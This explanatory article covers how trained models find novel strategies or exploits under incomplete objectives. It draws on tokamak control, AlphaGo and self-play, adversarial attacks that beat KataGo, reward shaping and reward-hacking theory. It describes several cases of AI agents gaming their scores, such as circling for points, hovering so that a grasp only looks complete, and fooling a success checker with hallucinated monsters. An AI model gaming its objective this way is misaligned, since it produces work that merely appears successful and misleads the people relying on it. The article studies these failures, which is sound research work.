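# When do learned models find solutions beyond human design? Learning from incomplete objectives

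## What does it mean to train a model on an incomplete objective?

In machine learning, people choose an objective, a quantity that measures how well a program is doing, instead of writing the program's rules themselves. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the program to improve that quantity, and the adjusted program is called a model. Designers can rarely put everything they care about into the objective, and what they leave out does not affect training. The result is sometimes a strategy or proof that no person had thought of, and sometimes behaviour that scores well but that nobody would accept. Researchers have seen both outcomes in games, robotics, language models and mathematics, and they saw both at once in at least one case, a controller for an experimental fusion reactor.

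### The tokamak controller

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse, away from the walls. The plasma does not stay in place by itself, and if it touches the wall it loses energy and can damage the vessel, so a control system has to keep adjusting the voltages on the magnetic coils. Engineers at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years refining such a system for their research tokamak. One part estimated the state of the plasma from magnetic sensors, and separate feedback loops then controlled the coils.

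In 2022, a team from the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss centre replaced all of this with a single neural network (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*). A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine what it computes. This network had about 266,000 weights. Ten thousand times a second, it took in 92 sensor readings and the targets for the plasma, and put out a voltage for each of 19 coils.

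The designers gave the model a reward, a number that scores its behaviour at each moment, but didn't specify which coils to use for what. For each property they cared about, such as the plasma's outline or current, they converted the gap between the target and the actual value into a score between 0 and 1. They then combined these scores into one number, in a way that favoured improving whichever property was doing worst. A second of perfect control scored 100. If the plasma hit the chamber wall, as Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check* explains, the run stopped with a penalty. The designers set similar limits on quantities such as coil current.

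Martin Riedmiller, a team lead at DeepMind, told the podcast TalkRL that the first controller to work on the real machine kept the plasma stable for two seconds by using coils meant for a different purpose. This surprised the physicists, who had doubted that a network could control the plasma at all. The strategy also put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine, and a human engineer would never have tried it. The DeepMind team did not know about the strain, so the reward did not penalize it. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again, because they were afraid that something would eventually break.

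*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team took those coils away from the controller and retrained it. Riedmiller's description is a little less specific. He says the team added a constraint against using the coils in that way, and that training then produced a different strategy. Degrave and colleagues do not tell the story in their paper, so the details rest on Riedmiller's recollection.

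The strategy was novel, effective and unacceptable, yet the reward behind it does not seem careless. Degrave and colleagues recommend a "minimally specified" reward because it leaves training the most freedom to find a good answer, and that freedom produced useful results elsewhere. When it was rewarded only for holding the plasma's position and current, the controller settled on a less elongated plasma, a shape that removes the vertical instability. It also drove the plasma current with a varying mixture of two groups of coils that conventional designs usually keep apart, which the team lists among the promising behaviours. Departing from the engineers' division of labour between coils was therefore welcome in one case and dangerous in another, but the reward did not distinguish between them. The difference depended on the strength of the machine, which the physicists knew but the training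 set-up did not include.

### Training as a search

The controller came out of reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error: behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up on the same machine, state the goal exactly. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. RL looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

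r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1, and the smaller it is, the less later rewards count. Degrave and colleagues used 0.99, with steps of a ten-thousandth of a second. A reward one hundredth of a second away therefore counted for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

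The search took place in a simulator. The controller network began with random weights, so its behaviour was useless at first. About 5,000 copies of the simulator ran in parallel while the controller tried varied voltages. A second network, the critic, learned to predict how much reward would follow from a given action, and the training procedure shifted the controller's weights towards actions with better predictions. After one to three days, the team froze the weights and put the controller on the real tokamak. Tracey and colleagues note that nothing computes the reward during the experiment, so the controller just runs a fixed policy that scored well in training.

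Other kinds of training work the same way but use a different quantity. When a model learns from examples with known answers, the quantity is usually a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from those answers. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Language models first learn to predict text this way. A language model at that stage, before any reinforcement learning (RL), is called a base model. Developers then commonly use RL to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding.

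In each case, training searches for a setting of the weights that scores well, without access to the reasons behind the score. If two settings score the same, something other than the objective determines which one training produces. An objective, together with its training data and environment, is under-specified when several different solutions satisfy it equally well but the designers would accept only some of them.

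Designers usually care about generalisation, meaning how well the model does in situations that were not part of its training. The tokamak controller had to generalise from a simulator to a real machine, and it did so without further adjustment. It helped that the designers had randomly varied the simulated plasma's pressure and resistance between runs, so that a policy suited to one exact plasma would score badly. Outside physicists interviewed by Physics World still thought wider use would depend on more accurate simulators.

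"Learned optimisation" has two meanings. It can refer to training itself, the search just described, which may produce a network that responds quickly with little or no search of its own. The tokamak controller is probably such a network. It had a few layers and 50 millionths of a second to compute each answer, which left little room to compare alternatives, so nearly all the searching was over before the experiment began. The phrase can also refer to a network that has itself learned to optimise. Given a new problem, such a network generates candidate answers and compares them, or improves one answer step by step, because networks that worked this way scored well in training. A clear example is a learned optimiser, a training rule that people obtained by training or search instead of writing it by hand, and which is used to improve another model's weights. When a network optimises in this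 way, there are two searches, and the network's own search may have a different objective from the designers' even if the network scores well on theirs.

### Where a specification can be incomplete

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to sort failures by where the designer went wrong. Among other things, it separates a wrong objective from a correct one with poor training data. Dharna and colleagues instead distinguish a flawed reward from a learning environment with too few constraints. Combining the two gives three places to look for the mistake: the objective, the training data and the environment.

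The score can omit part of what the designers want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on another. The arm instead flipped the red block upside down, which also raised that face. A fuller score would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Each condition is obvious once someone has seen the failure, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can list all such conditions in advance. Their example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Designers could easily add a penalty for broken vases, but the room contains many other things the robot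 could break.

Two different rules can earn the same reward in every training situation. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that learns its work in offices and then moves to a factory floor, where the same habits may be dangerous. Suppose one possible rule is "mop every dirty floor" and another is "mop every dirty floor unless there is live machinery on it". In an office, both rules produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. The score may correctly penalise mopping around live machinery, but that situation never arises during training. Adding factory floors to the training would help, but rewriting the score would not. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

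The environment can permit moves that nobody considered. In a benchmark built on the video game StarCraft II, small teams of RL agents fight battles against teams run by the computer. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments the rewards were climbing and training seemed to be going well. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the RL system controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over the fighting. The flaw was in the environment rather than in the reward for winning, and the researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary.

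The same benchmark's score was also incomplete. One version rewarded damage to the enemy, and agents trained on it let certain opponents regrow their shields so that there would be more shield to damage.

These categories overlap. Dharna and colleagues concede that the built-in AI case would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised agents for leaving the control area instead of changing the boundary. The label therefore depends partly on which fix people chose. Similarly, one could say that the tokamak's reward lacked a term for mechanical strain, or that its training environment included coils that should have been unavailable. The categories are still useful to a designer, mainly because the remedy for limited training situations is so different from the remedy for a bad score.

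### New and wanted are separate questions

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and Move 37 at the other. The program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Solutions along the spectrum are equally ingenious but differ in how correct the specification is. Krakovna and colleagues add that there is no objective way to tell the two types of solution apart.

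Novelty and value vary separately, though they are easy to confuse on that spectrum because everything on it is new. A student who copies a classmate's homework, another of their examples, is using an old trick. Many trained models do what their designers hoped by means that any expert would recognise. The term *novel solution* is clearer if reserved for one that works as intended and that people in the field had not designed or expected. An *exploit* is a solution that scores well but fails its purpose, whether or not anyone has seen it before. Reward hacking (also called specification gaming) means finding and using exploits.

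The coil strategy is hard to classify under these definitions because it did hold the plasma. It is an exploit only if the purpose included keeping the tokamak in working order, which of course it did, though no one had written that down. Riedmiller counts the episode as a source of physical insight as well as a problem. An expert can judge whether a strategy is new by comparing it with what the field already knows, but judging whether it is wanted requires knowing what the task was for, and people can reasonably disagree. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an exploit is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score.

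### Collected cases as evidence

Much of the evidence on this subject consists of stories that researchers shared informally for years. *AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, collects 26 of them, representing the work of more than 100 people. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved. The other ten, including the tokamak case, come from published interviews, papers and blog posts. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave and focus on surprises people came across while working on something else.

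The collection shows that surprises occur with more than one method. It includes RL agents in games, an image-translation network, an evolutionary search over a physical circuit, and several language models. In one case, researchers removed the rule that ended a simulated humanoid's run when it fell. The humanoid then fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Years earlier, an evolutionary method had produced a six-legged robot that turned upside down and travelled without using its feet. Since different algorithms found such similar tricks, the tasks probably explain them more than any one algorithm does.

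Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. They may well be right, but their 26 cases cannot show it, because they were chosen for being surprising. Dharna and colleagues asked their networks and the public for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. They also approached some researchers directly, including people who had already told them a good story at a conference. The mix of discoveries and exploits among the cases also cannot show which is more common in practice. The list of around 60 exploits that Krakovna and colleagues had gathered by 2020 has the same limitation. To estimate a rate, someone has to fix a set of tasks before knowing the results and then count every run, including those in which the model did what everyone expected.

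## Can a model find strategies that no expert had thought of?

In games such as Go and poker, the objective is about as complete as it can be. The rules determine who has won, winning is all the designers want, and any winning strategy is acceptable, however odd it looks. The tokamak controller's reward, by contrast, left out the strain on the machine. Because the rules leave open only how to win, games are a good place to test whether training can produce methods that experts have missed.

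### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. People have studied the game for thousands of years, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo drew on their knowledge. Its policy network learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through RL. Its value network learned to predict the winner from a position, and a search procedure used both networks to look ahead. In March 2016, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

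AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. David Silver of DeepMind, whose recollections Dharna and colleagues reprint, says Go players learn to use it only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing the program's stones had made a mistake. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Imitating experts would therefore almost never have produced it, so the move must owe a lot to the search and the training on its own games that AlphaGo added to imitation.

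### How self-play works

One move is still weak evidence. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a better test because it learned without any human games. It started with random weights and the rules, and improved by playing against itself (self-play). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the procedure.

A single network takes a board position and produces a policy and a value. The policy, p, is a probability for each possible move. The value, v, forecasts the result and is close to 1 if the player to move will probably win and close to −1 if that player will probably lose.

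Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a single line of play, choosing at every step the move with the highest

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far by following that move. P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. U therefore steers the search towards moves with a high probability but few trials, and its effect shrinks as trials accumulate. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in Q for every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program chooses its move using the search probabilities, π, which are higher for moves the search tried more often.

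The game's result, z, is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the forecast was wrong, and −πᵀ log p is large when the network gave low probabilities to moves that the search favoured. The remaining term discourages large weights, and the constant c sets how strongly. The updated network then plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

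The search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would alone, because it looks ahead. Training adjusts the network to produce something close to those moves without searching. The next search then starts from a better first guess and can use its 1,600 simulations to improve on it. Silver describes the process as stacking "micro discoveries" millions of times. The opponent improves at the same pace, so the games are easy at first and get harder. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls this a natural curriculum. The loss doesn't reward similarity to human play, so a series of small improvements can lead the program away from everything in the Go books.

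AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict expert moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This suggests that AlphaGo Zero was not just playing human Go more accurately.

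AlphaGo Zero found several joseki by itself. These are standard sequences of moves in the corners, which players have refined over centuries. Ten hours into training, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. By 47 hours, it was one that professionals also commonly play, but the program later came to prefer a variation that nobody had known. It had already played the human sequences, so it did not prefer the new variation simply because it had never come across them. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

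Whether a strategy counts as new can depend on when it is found. Dharna and colleagues describe M-FOS, a 2022 method for training agents that repeatedly play the same simple game with each other. The agents learned a form of extortion, a way of holding an opponent to a smaller share of the gains. Theorists had identified it no more than a decade earlier, but the agents had no access to that work, so it would have counted as a machine discovery if the agents had found it first.

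### Risks that experts avoid

Libratus, a poker program, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. The Gradient's *Libratus* puts its winning margin at 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Dharna and colleagues call it a neural-network agent, but Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe a game-theoretic calculation. They explain that Libratus first computed a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified version of the game, then worked out a more detailed strategy for a later part of the game when play reached it. The case therefore shows that search and calculation in general can produce strategies without human precedent.

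Libratus's overbets struck the professionals most. With $100 in the pot, a human would usually bet between $25 and $100, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Noam Brown recalls players with the second-best possible hand sitting for five minutes, trying to decide whether Libratus was bluffing. Strong players had dismissed such bets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason. Overbets work if the program makes them in the right spots, with the right mixture of strong and weak hands. Brown says they have since become much more popular in high-stakes poker.

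Meta built Diplodocus in 2022 to play a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. Each player controls a European power before the First World War and has to guess from the others' moves who might cooperate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that self-play alone is not enough in a game where success depends on cooperating with people. Diplodocus's training therefore rewarded winning but kept its play close to a model of human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

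Even with this pull towards human habits, Diplodocus did things that experienced players avoid. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany it built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on another Meta program, told Dharna and colleagues that most French players failed to attack because they did not see a naval Germany as a threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

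Dharna and colleagues attribute this boldness to RL's objective of maximising expected reward, which is an average. Suppose a cautious plan always earns 4 points, and a bold one earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The bold plan averages 5, so training favours it. Human experts often give more weight to the worst case and keep a safety margin. Zijlstra thinks that he and other experienced players could probably improve their average by adopting the German opening, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

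This explanation fits Diplodocus well, so part of the surprise came from a difference in aims. An expert may know that a gamble works out well on average and still not want to take it. The explanation fits the overbets less well, because professionals seem to have avoided them mostly because overbetting had a bad reputation, and changed their minds once they saw it used properly.

### What people learned from the programs

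A strategy that only a machine can use might work because of calculation that no person could match. If people can learn a strategy and play better with it, it contains something they can understand. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of such learning in 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, an open-source program trained by self-play, to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's preferred move. The smaller the gap, the better the human move. They also recorded the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in the database.

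The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before then, the moves that made this departure were about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, so new moves became almost as good as the rest.

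Shin and colleagues found several signs that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose for moves 21 to 50 too, although 99% of games are already unprecedented by move 21. When the team added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that copying those moves would no longer count as novel, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

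The timing alone cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment strengthens the case. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. However, the study used KataGo to evaluate moves, and KataGo is the same kind of program that people learned from, so the study would miss any error that KataGo shares with those programs.

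Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new ideas directly from the network. AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess as well as Go. The team compared its internal activity along its chosen line of play, a⁺, with its activity along a worse line, a⁻. They looked for a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible such that v·a⁺ ≥ v·a⁻ at each step, and treated it as a candidate for a concept that is more active when AlphaZero follows its plan.

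Most candidate concepts were useless or familiar. The first filter kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of them. The second removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in AlphaZero's games described them no better than patterns in human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

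| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right, because the sample was tiny, a "correct" answer meant AlphaZero's answer, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The Go data are much stronger evidence that people can learn from these programs, though they don't identify particular ideas as the chess study does.

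### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is far better than the best human players by any ordinary measure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to defeat it. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network instead of its own to predict KataGo's replies.

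The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked that strategy, a new adversary found another, called the cyclic attack. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

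The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it has learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well.

A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned the attack, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo.

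The cyclic attack is a novel solution. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had practised with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the attack before.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after researchers trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

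The first two rows below come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. "Search" is the number of positions the defending program examined per move.

| Defending program | Attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | new cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
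| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with that rule and its input marks the moves the rule makes illegal.

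The defences did help. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the new cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games once the nine-round version searched 4,096 positions. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on every system they tried to protect, often with a small fraction of the compute used to train the defender.

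### Average skill and worst-case skill

AlphaGo Zero's training sampled positions evenly from recent self-play games, so it minimises the average loss, E[l(s)], over the positions s that arise in the program's own play. Misjudging a position that never comes up doesn't affect this average. Even the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longest training run reached only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. Ratings also measure performance against the usual opponents. The worst case depends on *exploitability*, which is how much better the most damaging possible opponent would do than if both sides played perfectly.

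Idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice self-play can leave such weaknesses in place. Both players use the same network, so if it misjudges a ring of stones, neither is likely to attempt the capture that would reveal the mistake.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) provides direct evidence that self-play can reinforce errors as well as correct them, using two small games for which perfect play is known. Players in losing positions sometimes won because their opponent, the same program, missed the right reply. The value network then learned from the misleading result. These findings cannot establish how much the problem matters in Go.

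Missing positions cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo remained vulnerable after practising on cyclic positions. It handled the ones it had seen but failed when the ring was larger or the stones inside it had a different shape. Humans find all these variations about equally easy to defend against. The network seems to have learned particular cases without the general rule. KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups, but the vision transformer failed too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play against a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning, and suggest training against a varied population instead. All the systems they attacked had learned by self-play, so testing that idea still requires a comparison with a strong program that learned some other way.

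These games had a complete objective but incomplete training data. Many different networks could do equally well in self-play and still evaluate a ring of stones differently, so more self-play wins do little to distinguish them.

KataGo's public training run continues. It adopted a stronger large network for self-play in April 2026 and was training transformer models by September. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. Their transformer result is a reason not to assume that the new architecture has removed the weakness, and greater playing strength wouldn't show that it has gone. Checking whether the current networks still have it would require training a new adversary against them.

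## What happens when the score leaves out part of what was wanted?

Few tasks have an objective as complete as winning at Go, so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. People choose a proxy because it usually tracks the goal well in ordinary cases. But training searches for high scores, and the highest scores may lie in unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, summarizes the problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is an adage and does not always hold. Several theorems and experiments now identify conditions under which a proxy fails and give some measure of how badly.

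### Five exploits

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats and score points by hitting targets along the course. The game gives no direct reward for getting round the course, but people take for granted that the aim of a race is to finish it. The AI company OpenAI included the game in a benchmark, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

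A reward learned from human judgement can also leave out part of what was wanted. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects without writing a reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips, all shown from the same angle, and chose the clip in each pair that came closer to a grasp. The training procedure inferred a reward from these choices. The person was judging how a grasp looked from that angle, so the inferred reward didn't require the hand to touch the object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

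In a hide-and-seek game from 2020, the score accurately rewarded finding or avoiding the other team but left out the requirement that agents move in physically realistic ways. Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. At first the playground had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. After the researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving, the teams developed the sort of tactics the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways, and seekers used ramps to get over walls. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. A real person standing on a box can't make it slide by pushing on themselves, but the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through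 the corner of the playground, out of the seekers' reach.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The search varied the connections on a programmable circuit board and kept the variants that scored well. The researchers withheld capacitors, which normally set the frequency, to force an unusual design. Their score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second, and steadiness over a sampling period of two thousandths of a second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver. Tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified the signals they picked up from nearby computers. Those signals happened to stay steady long enough to score well. The score did not require the circuit to generate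 the wave itself, or to keep it steady for longer than the sampling period.

The last case comes from NetHack, a dungeon game released in 1987. One research task requires an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with extra rewards based on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. It succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods. The researchers found that the agent stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. This causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it because it didn't test whether the Oracle was real.

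### Rewards for partial progress

NetHack also shows why designers accept proxies. Winning is easy to detect, but it is so rare that agents can't learn from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

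Adding rewards for intermediate steps is known as reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of how it goes wrong. A cyclist loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth earns a point each time. Without discounting, doing this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, researchers rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

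Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the bonus is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. Moving forward still earns a bonus of 3, but moving back now costs 3, so a trip there and back gains nothing from the bonuses.

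The same cancellation happens over any run. The discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (If γ is 1, the final state must have a potential of zero.) What remains depends only on where the run started. The bonus therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment.

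Krakovna and colleagues blame the CoastRunners exploit on a shaping reward that was not potential-based. That seems right, but making it potential-based would not have been enough. The theorem guarantees that such shaping preserves the behaviour favoured by the original reward, and CoastRunners had no original reward for progress. The designers would have needed to add a reward for finishing the race. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the size of the other rewards.

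### Can a proxy be safe for every policy?

Ng and colleagues' bonus preserves the ranking of policies exactly. A designer might settle for less, namely a proxy that ignores some differences between policies but never gets one backwards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when such proxies exist. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

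J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy score but makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers. It still gives some sets equal scores when the owner prefers one of them, but such ties are harmless under the definition.

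This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but 0 under the proxy. A policy that cleans just the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing is worth 0.5 under both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though the owner prefers the first. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value.

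The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward treats all policies as equal. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Mixing them in different proportions produces every value in between. Suppose some other policy equals a mixture with 40% of the best policy under the true reward, but one with 60% under the proxy. The 50% mixture is then better than that policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy. An unhackable proxy rules out such reversals, so both rewards must match every policy to the same mixture. Skalse and colleagues use a different argument for policies that choose afresh in each state. They also show that considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help. However, useful unhackable proxies do exist for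 any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike.

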